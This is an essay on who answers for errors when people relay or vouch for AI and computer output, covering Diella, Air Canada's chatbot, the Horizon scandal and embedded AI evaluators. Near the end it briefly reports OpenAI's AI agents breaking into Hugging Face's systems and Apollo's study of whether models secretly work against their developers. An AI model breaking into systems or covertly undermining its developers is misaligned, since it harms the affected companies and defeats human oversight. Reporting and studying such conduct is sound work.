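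Answering for a mistake can mean explaining it, compensating the victim or accepting punishment, and one party may not be able to do all three. Suppose a nurse passes on an AI system's advice to halve a dose of blood-pressure tablets, and the patient has a stroke. The nurse can explain what she told the patient, and the hospital can pay compensation, but perhaps only the developer can find out why the system gave that advice and stop it from giving similar advice again.

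### When a person takes the blame for a machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described the first kind of misplaced blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused on the mistakes of operators or pilots whose equipment had given them a confusing picture of what was happening.

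A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how hard it can be to divide blame fairly. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. It also found that the car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The board criticised how Uber assessed risks and supervised its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

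Vasquez was partly to blame, because her job in the car was to watch the road. But Uber had designed that job, and people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Prosecutors charged her but none of the people who had decided what the software should do about someone crossing the road away from a junction.

Experiments suggest that the public divides blame in a similar way. Awad, Levine and colleagues (*Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, 2020) asked people about imagined crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less.

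A nurse who must check an AI system's advice is in a similar position to the safety driver. If she misses an error, both she and the system have made a mistake, and the experiment suggests that people would be too lenient towards the system. Unlike the driver, who has seconds to act, she may have an hour, but the extra time doesn't help her much if she can't see how the system reached its answer.

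### When a machine takes the blame for a person

Hohenstein and Jung (2020) found the opposite shift in blame, from the human to the AI, in *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone*. Participants chatted with a partner on either an ordinary messaging app or one that offered "smart replies", short AI-suggested responses that users can send with a tap. Some conversations went well and others badly, which gave four conditions.

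When a conversation with smart replies went badly, participants assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and less to their partner. They seem to have thought the AI pushed their partner into saying the wrong thing. When a conversation went well, they did not treat the AI as responsible in the same way. The presence of smart replies also increased trust between the people talking.

This was a laboratory conversation with little at stake, and the AI supplied only short suggestions that the sender could ignore. A later experiment by Khadpe and colleagues gives the idea weak support at best. Participants imagined a friend sending them a message that blamed them, and they found him barely any warmer when the message was labelled as written with help from AI.

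*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), a study of potential jurors, comes closer to the nurse's case. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI advised a doctor on treatment and the patient came to harm. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants judged the doctor less liable when she accepted a recommendation of standard care than when she rejected it, but rejecting a recommendation of unusual care gave her no comparable protection.

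The AI's agreement therefore gave the doctor some protection. That could harm patients, because a doctor who expects a jury to punish her for disagreeing with the system has a reason to endorse advice she doubts.

These findings fit together if people assign blame partly according to who seemed to have a choice. The safety driver's job was to step in, so her failure to act looked like a choice. The person sending smart replies seemed to be under the AI's influence. An organisation or an intermediary can encourage either impression without changing how much the person could have done. A nurse who tells a patient "the system recommends" directs later blame to the system, while a hospital that advertises "our nurses check every answer" directs it to the nurse.

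### Anila Bisha and Albania's AI minister

The Albanian actor Anila Bisha has faced public anger over an AI system she does not control. In December 2024 she signed a contract that let the government use her face and voice for a year. The contract covered Diella, a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians obtain official documents (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

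Bisha described the work in a television interview that NOA's *Aktorja Anila Bisha padit Këshillin e Ministrave dhe AKSHI-n për ‘Diellën’* (2026) reproduces. She talked without a break for up to half an hour so that the makers could capture her mouth movements, and spent five hours recording texts for the site. When the interviewer asked whether Diella would also give answers outside those texts, Bisha said she didn't know. She said her own contribution was "only the face and the voice".

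On 11 September 2025 Bisha watched from home as Prime Minister Edi Rama presented his new cabinet and introduced Diella as a minister. Rama said the virtual minister would help make public tenders, the competitions for government contracts, completely free of corruption. A week later the avatar addressed parliament on a large screen. The speech included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," according to DW.

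Bisha at first took the appointment with good humour and told the interviewer her dealings with the government's technology agency had been excellent, but she later changed her mind. According to Radio Nacional's *Ankesa për Diellan, Gjykata rrëzon kërkesën e aktores Anila Bisha*, she has faced harassment online and unwanted attention in the street, and says people who dislike the prime minister now hate her too. Shehu reports that she was worried about what her double would say in parliament.

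In February 2026 Bisha went to court against the Council of Ministers, the technology agency, the company that helped produce the avatar, and Rama. She asked for €1 million and for the government to stop using her face and voice until the case was over. She argues that she agreed to a digital assistant and that nobody asked her about a minister. Elton Peppo, a law professor at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that Albanian law treats a face and a voice as personal data, and that using them beyond the agreed purpose or period is a breach.

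Albania's government denied misusing the actor's image. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) quotes Manjola Hasa, head of the government's media agency, who called the lawsuit "meaningless" but welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court.

On 23 February a judge refused to suspend the avatar. NOA's *Kërkoi 1 milion USD nga 'Diella' për përdorim imazhi, Gjykata Administrative rrëzon* (2026) says that the judge also refused compensation, but Radio Nacional says only that the judge refused a temporary order while the main case continued. Radio Nacional's version is more likely to be right, because a judge deciding on a temporary order would not normally settle a claim for damages, and The Independent's *Actor turned into 'AI minister' without her consent* reports that Bisha's lawyers planned to claim damages in a separate lawsuit. Six months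 later, IntelliNews's *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described her complaint as an allegation that the government rejected, and mentioned no final judgment.

### Whose words Diella speaks

Goffman's roles help to show why the anger at Bisha is misplaced. When she recorded the texts for e-Albania, she was the animator of words that other people had written. In parliament, the animator was software using a face and voice modelled on hers, and she heard the speech at the same time as everyone else.

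Who writes Diella's words depends on what Diella is doing. When a citizen asks e-Albania for a birth certificate, a program composes or selects the reply. The journalist Nicole Anliker writes that the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed this chatbot with Microsoft. Diella's speech to parliament was a prepared political argument, so a person in or near the government probably wrote it, though nobody has been named. Shehu quotes the technology expert Besmir Semanaj, who says there is no public evidence that Diella has become an autonomous decision-maker.

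The principal is the government, and Rama in particular. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) explains that two presidential decrees of September 2025 made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. AKSHI also reports to him. Tirana Times quotes his half-joking remark about Diella at a conference in Berlin: "She is my daughter and she is very loyal to her father."

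Other statements under Diella's name make this harder to see. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, which relays the Spanish newspaper El País, quotes the avatar's answer to critics in parliament. The avatar claimed that it had no relatives to favour or friends to give contracts to, and that its loyalty was "mathematical". But the people who run the program do have relatives and friends. The consultant Erjon Curraj points out in 24 Ore's *OCCRP* that even an advanced system depends on whoever builds it, supplies its data, maintains it and checks its results.

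Those people soon came under suspicion. In December 2025 an Albanian court placed senior AKSHI officials under house arrest. IntelliNews, summarising an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that prosecutors accuse officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The agency's director and deputy director face charges of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, but as of August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted anyone. According to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*, the director has left her post and reports regularly to prosecutors, who have seized assets worth €40 million from her and four others.

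The accusations matter to anyone deciding how far to trust Diella, although they do not show that anyone tampered with it, and its development was not among the suspect tenders. A bidder who hears that a machine with no friends will oversee a tender should want to know who can change the machine's settings, which the bidder cannot learn from Bisha's face.

### Whom the police would arrest

Digi24 reports that opposition politicians asked the government whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and sarcastically suggested the programmer. Rama says the government has given Diella only the job of processing data quickly, not the power to govern or make final decisions.

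Albania's Constitutional Court gave a fuller answer in a case that 39 opposition members of parliament brought against the two decrees. It rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and found that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. It also held that when an official body acts through AI, the body or official given the power by law always remains responsible and cannot use the technology as an excuse.

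The government won the case on the ground that its virtual minister is not a minister. The judges did not decide whether the decrees were constitutional, because they held that the decrees set no general rules of the kind they could review and that the politicians lacked standing to raise a dispute about the division of powers. Two judges disagreed and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

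The ruling has not changed how the government presents Diella. In mid-November the avatar announced a reform of public purchasing in a video. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* still calls it the virtual minister and quotes it as saying that it felt valued when the prime minister asked it to take part. In the same speech, it claimed 20,000 conversations a day with citizens on e-Albania.

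The court's principle is sound, but a company that lost a tender could find it hard to use. The company would complain about the body that awarded the contract, since the law gives that body the power to decide. If a fault in Diella was the cause, AKSHI would hold the evidence, and the decrees make Rama responsible for how the platform runs. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be open to audit, but IntelliNews notes that the government has not fully explained how Diella will oversee tenders. Until it does, a losing bidder cannot tell whether a person or a program marked its offer down.

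### A company and its chatbot

A Canadian case applied a similar principle to a private company. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give the reduction to people who had already travelled, as another page of the website explained. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

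In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

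The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small. The tribunal also did not have to investigate how the chatbot worked. Air Canada gave it no information about that, and Moffatt could win without any because he had a screenshot of the answer and the correct policy was on the website. A patient who received bad medical advice would have more to prove. She would need to show what the advice was, that a careful hospital would not have given it, and that it caused her injury.

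A human intermediary could make the first of these steps harder. If an airline employee had relayed the chatbot's words to Moffatt by phone, he might have had only his memory of the call. Air Canada could then have said the employee misread the screen, and the employee could have said the screen was wrong.

An intermediary who works for the deployer adds little to a victim's chance of compensation, because employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work. An intermediary who doesn't work for the deployer could reduce that chance. If a pastor recommends a health chatbot to his congregation as a favour to its developer, the developer may argue that he spoke only for himself. A member of the congregation who came to harm might then have a stronger claim against the pastor, who has no money, than against the wealthy developer.

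### Witnesses for a computer

The Horizon scandal shows how much damage people can do when they vouch for a computer system that is wrong. Horizon is the accounting software that the British Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. It came from the company that became Fujitsu's British arm and did not use AI. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. It demanded that subpostmasters make up the shortfall and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

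Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He put the number of people convicted at about 1,000 and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened. He concluded that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate."

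Defendants found it very hard to challenge the data. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, a statute required the party relying on computer evidence to show that the computer was working, but Parliament repealed it. A subpostmaster who said Horizon had invented a shortfall needed evidence of a fault, and the records of faults belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office.

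Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who knew Horizon very well, gave evidence about the system for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra of theft. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with those of 38 others.

In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that Jenkins knew of faults in Horizon and had failed to disclose them in his evidence. Lawyers for the convicted subpostmasters did not see that advice until 2020. Jenkins told the inquiry that he had not understood the duties of an expert witness. Few people were better placed to explain what could go wrong with Horizon, but a guarantor's knowledge protects the public only if she also reports evidence against the system.

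Spokespeople further from the system had a different problem, because they relied on colleagues to tell them how it worked. In January 2015 Paula Vennells, then the Post Office's chief executive, was preparing to appear before a committee of MPs. She emailed colleagues to ask whether anyone could change a branch's accounts from outside it. "What is the true answer?" she wrote, and then "I need to say no it is not possible". Fujitsu's staff could do it, as a High Court judge found in 2019. Vennells had asked for the truth, but colleagues who read the email would also have seen which answer she hoped for.

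The subpostmasters were in a moral crumple zone. They had to use Horizon, could not inspect it and paid when it failed. The witnesses who vouched for the system helped to keep the blame on them, because a jury that might have doubted a computer printout heard an expert explain it.

### Proposed Rule 707

Machine output can also reach a court with nobody to explain it. In the United States, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party calling an expert witness to show that the testimony more likely than not will help the court, rests on sufficient facts and applies reliable methods reliably. Suppose an insurer has a program that analyses photographs of a burnt house and concludes that the owner started the fire. If a fire investigator gave that opinion, her testimony would have to meet that test. The insurer might try to avoid it by submitting the program's report without her.

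Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. If a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert, and Rule 702 would apply to the same statement from a witness, the judge could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's standards. The proposal would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published the proposal in August 2025, and public comment closed on 16 February 2026. The proposal is not in force. A federal rule of evidence also needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress then has at least seven months to block it, so this one could not take effect before December 2027.

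The rule would make it harder to present a program's opinion as plain fact. The insurer would have to show how often the program was right about fires like this one, probably through an expert. But the rule might not have helped the subpostmasters even if England had had one like it. Horizon's output was a set of accounts, which a court could easily regard as a business record rather than the kind of opinion an expert gives. An expert also appeared at Misra's trial, but Misra did not have Fujitsu's record of known faults, and the jury believed the system.

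### What a named person can and cannot answer for

Naming a responsible person gives the public somebody to question. A patient who knows which doctor approved the dose can ask why, and the doctor cannot plausibly reply that nobody decided. Being named can also make the doctor more careful, since she has a reputation and perhaps a licence to lose. But making her responsible for errors she can't detect will not reduce them, and it may make her reluctant to use the system at all, or to admit that she used it.

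A spokesperson's answer is worth little unless she knows what the system said, how often it is wrong on similar questions and what earlier complaints revealed. She also needs the power to reject the advice, stop using the system and get the fault corrected. Bisha had neither the knowledge nor the power. Vasquez could brake but could not change how the software dealt with pedestrians. Rama is formally responsible for Diella and can switch it off, but that does not mean he could explain how it had scored a particular bid.

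Even a well-informed nurse sees only her own patients. Suppose 50 nurses at a hospital each pass on 400 pieces of an AI system's advice in a year, and one piece in 200 is dangerously wrong. Each nurse will pass on about two of these errors, and if the hospital treats them as her personal failures, she may well agree. The hospital would have about 100 errors in its records, enough to show that the fault was in the system, but somebody would have to add them up to see this. In the Post Office case, many subpostmasters said the helpline had told them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon.

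## Which rules would make an intermediary worth trusting?

A rule for intermediaries is worth having if it makes the public less likely to receive a wrong message backed by a trusted person. Before choosing such rules, a hospital or government should consider whether it needs a trusted person at all. It could let the AI system speak for itself under a clear label, or rely on regulators and auditors, as the public already does for aircraft and medicines.

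### Letting the system speak for itself

An AI system that talks to patients directly and is labeled as AI doesn't rely on anyone else's reputation. No intermediary can leave out a warning, and the patient has a written record, like the screenshot that helped Jake Moffatt win his case against Air Canada. The system can also answer at midnight for almost no extra cost. The label would probably reduce its influence only slightly, at least on policy questions like those Gallegos and colleagues tested.

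However, the label only identifies who wrote the advice, so people still can't tell from it whether the advice is right. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people often accepted wrong answers even when they recognised the adviser as an AI. Direct access also leaves out people who cannot read or who speak a language the system handles badly, such as some of the villagers in Rajasthan.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, makes some labelling compulsory. Developers must make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

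Under this exemption, a person who vouches for a text can take the place of a label. That is reasonable if she checked the text, but much less so if she only skimmed it. Neither duty clearly covers spoken advice. When a nurse reads an AI system's answer aloud to a patient, the patient is dealing with the nurse, and nobody has published anything.

### Using people who are independent of the owner

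The case for an independent intermediary is that she is free to say no. A nurse whose employer sells the system would find it hard to refuse, so her endorsement is weaker evidence. An independent doctor can also ask a patient about her kidneys before passing on the system's advice to halve a dose.

An independent intermediary must still decide whether to recommend one option or set out several. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes an advocate, who tries to narrow people's choice to one option, from an honest broker, who sets out the options and leaves the choice to them. A nurse acting as an advocate would tell the patient to halve her dose. As an honest broker, the nurse would explain that the patient could halve the dose, stay on it while measuring her blood pressure for a week, or see a doctor first.

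Pielke accepts both open advocacy and honest brokering. He objects to stealth advocacy, in which someone claims only to report the science while pushing a particular choice. If a hospital rewarded nurses for the number of patients who followed the system's advice, a nurse who presented herself as a neutral explainer would be a stealth advocate. Honest brokering takes longer, though, and a frightened patient may just want to know what to do.

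Court interpreters work under stricter rules. In US federal courts, an interpreter must translate everything people say without adding, omitting, changing or explaining anything. She must also disclose conflicts of interest and tell the court if something prevents her from doing the job properly. A health worker under these rules could not turn "probably safe" into "safe".

But the ban on explaining would also stop a cultural translator from doing much of what makes her useful, such as suggesting substitutes for egg and fish to a vegetarian family. She could give the system's answer in full, then add her own explanation and make clear that it is hers. This would take longer, and the family might remember only her explanation.

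In the US, the Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides require people who endorse a product to give their honest opinion and disclose any payment that the audience would not expect. An expert must also have examined the product as thoroughly as her field would normally require, so a doctor could not use her title to praise a medical chatbot she had never tested. But the guides do not generally require a company to disclose how many other doctors it asked, so it could comply and still publicise the only one who agreed to endorse its chatbot.

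### Relying on institutions

Most people can't judge whether an aircraft or a medicine is safe, so they rely on institutions that can. Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that public trust in AI also has to rest on institutions. People encounter too many AI systems to assess each one, so they need to see that somebody sets rules and enforces them. Knowles and Richards attribute public distrust of AI to the lack of such a regulatory system, and they want companies to document their systems in a form that outsiders can audit. If they are right, hiring a well-liked doctor to speak for a company's system won't remove the cause of the distrust.

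The security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust in *AI and Trust* (2023). Interpersonal trust is trust in someone's character and intentions, as when you ask a friend to deliver a package. Social trust is confidence that a stranger or a service will behave predictably, mainly because laws and technology constrain them, and only this kind of trust can support a worldwide parcel service.

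Schneier thinks people confuse the two, and that companies profit when customers treat a service as a friend. He was worried about chatbots that talk like people, but a human spokesperson could make the mistake even easier. A patient may be right to trust her nurse and still not notice that she is also relying on a developer she has never met.

One of Schneier's remedies is to give organisations that hold people's data fiduciary duties, like those that require doctors, lawyers and accountants to act in their clients' interests. Such duties would also help with intermediaries, because they specify whose interests an intermediary must serve. A paid online creator has no such duty to her followers, but a doctor who passes on an AI system's advice must still put her patient first, even if the hospital would like more patients to follow the system.

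Institutions have weaknesses too. Schneier concedes that social trust depends on rules, which can build in prejudice and leave little room for individual circumstances. A nurse who knows her patient can make up for some of that. People also judge institutions partly by the staff they meet. The sociologist Anthony Giddens, whose theory Knowles and Richards draw on, gave the example of cabin crew, whose cheerfulness reassures passengers about a system they cannot inspect.

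A more serious problem is that anyone regulating AI has few agreed tests, unlike regulators of aircraft and medicines. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of whether humans could lose control of AI is too young for companies to make standard claims that an auditor could verify. She wants companies to publish their evidence so that standards can develop. Researchers quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) say that test results often fail to predict how a system will behave outside the test.

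Doctors can mark a chatbot's answers, which should make it easier to find out how often it recommends the wrong dose. But a patient who took the wrong dose may never learn why she fell ill, whereas passengers can see that planes rarely crash. A regulator of medical AI would have to collect and publish such errors before it could earn the kind of trust that aviation regulators have.

### What each rule would fix

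An institution can also enforce rules on the people who speak for a system. The table lists six such rules.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say who wrote the words | Listeners take a machine's advice for the speaker's own | The speaker loses some trust | Experiments on trust and persuasion |
| Publish the system's full output beside the spoken version | The intermediary drops warnings or adds her own beliefs | Time and privacy | Mostly argument |
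| Let someone other than the owner appoint and pay | The owner picks or buys friendly voices | Somebody else must find the money | A field experiment on pollution auditors |
| Use several intermediaries who cannot confer | One person's mistakes or views go unnoticed | More staff and delay | Mostly argument |
| Protect the right to refuse or dissent | People endorse claims they doubt | Mistaken refusals hold up good advice | Argument and past cases |
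| Give the public direct access to the system | Listeners depend entirely on the intermediary | Helps only those who can use it | Mostly argument |

The best evidence for any of these rules comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that assigned some plants an auditor at random, paid the auditor from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. Auditors chosen by the plants often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited polluted less.

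The experiment changed several things at once, so independent pay alone might not have been enough. It is also easier to recheck a measurement of a chimney's smoke than to agree on the quality of a chatbot's advice. But the auditors' job was much like a guarantor's, and many gave false assurances when the companies they audited chose and paid them.

Publishing the full output would probably help a second expert more than an ordinary listener. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, people did not always prefer the more faithful version, even when they could see the original. A hospital also cannot post advice for a patient on a public website, but it could give her a printed copy, which a relative or another doctor could read later.

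A second intermediary could catch omissions that the patient would miss. Suppose two translators each leave out an important warning in one message in ten, independently of each other. If both translate the same message, the second will include the warning in nine out of ten cases where the first dropped it, and comparing the two versions will expose the omission. But if the hospital has trained both to avoid frightening patients, they will tend to drop the same warnings, and the comparison will expose far fewer omissions.

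Checking every message this way would be slow, as the nurse-midwives' long delays in Rajasthan suggest. A hospital could check a sample instead. A second translator who independently rendered 20 of a nurse's 400 messages in a year would have about an 85% chance (1 − 0.91²⁰) of exposing at least one omission. Finding one would not protect the patients whose messages nobody checked, but it would show the hospital that the nurse was dropping warnings.

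A right to refuse protects the public only if the public hears about the refusals. Simon Clarke's warning about the Post Office's expert witness could not help the convicted subpostmasters until their lawyers saw it years later. A hospital could publish how many of its doctors had declined to vouch for a system, and why. Patients could then give those refusals some weight, even if a few of the doctors were wrong.

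Direct access might improve an intermediary's accuracy even when few people use it. If one villager in twenty checks the chatbot's answer for herself, a health worker who doesn't know which one will check has a reason to be careful with all of them. Researchers could test this by telling only some health workers that villagers could look up the answers.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

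In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised something close to several of these rules. Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, known as embedded evaluation, and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Embedded evaluators are potential guarantors because they examine a company's claims about its systems and tell the public whether they agree, though they do not deliver an AI system's advice to patients.

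AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, sets out what would make embedded evaluators credible. It says they should control their own reports, do no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Companies should admit several evaluators, let them publish their disagreements, and protect them from retaliation. They should also give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees and let them talk to staff one to one.

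The companies initially wanted more control than that. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. Both were worried about trade secrets. This is a real difficulty because the details of how a company trains a model may also be the best evidence of how risky it is.

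On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun work with broad access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's terms and the more restrictive terms for other evaluators, some of whom need Anthropic's approval to publish. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements. For the last two, it uses the accounts in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

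| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | A team that OpenAI must approve, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, plus selected tests and records |
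| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise, and Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with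 the assessors.

Evaluators can at least describe some of these limits in public, so readers will know that information is missing, though they may not learn what it is. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

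### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators are funded in different ways. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published by Anthropic, announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so a finding that damaged confidence in the technology could hurt that work.

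Evaluators funded by donations can still have conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many evaluators share funders and staff with one another and with the industry. One of METR's board members, for example, was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. This does not show that either group's findings are wrong, but it makes any agreement between them weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

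Evaluators who take no money from companies still depend on them for access. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Reuters, they told readers that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in future had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stood by their findings and deserve credit for their candour. But they had a reason to keep developers happy, similar to the one the Gujarat auditors had to please their clients. A regulator that could compel access would remove that reason.

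The investigators also needed AI for their analysis. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that they had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'. An evaluator who passes on an agent's summary without checking it is only relaying it, even if the public thinks she is vouching for it.

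### What the evaluators have published

METR published two reports about Anthropic on 5 November. Anthropic says the work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, but the reports give some idea of what an evaluator with inside access can tell the public. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

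Readers have a reason to believe an intermediary's agreement with a company if it has also been willing to contradict that company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

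Outsiders could not check most of the reasoning, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it means the public has to rely on METR's reputation, even though METR was invited so that people would rely less on Anthropic's.

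The right to dissent came into question at OpenAI before the assessments began. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and it is unclear from the public accounts who is right. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators may learn less from the staff they are allowed to interview, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

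These arrangements remain voluntary. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators in the leading companies. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. An evaluator can publish a fault she finds, unless the company redacts it, but she cannot order a repair or stop a release.

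A paper that Bogen co-wrote also warns that industry proposals for evaluation mostly concern catastrophic risks and may miss other harms. Apollo, for instance, is studying whether OpenAI's models secretly work against their developers, which has little to do with whether a chatbot recommends the right dose of blood-pressure medication. A hospital that cited Apollo's report to reassure patients about its chatbot would be claiming an endorsement that Apollo never gave.
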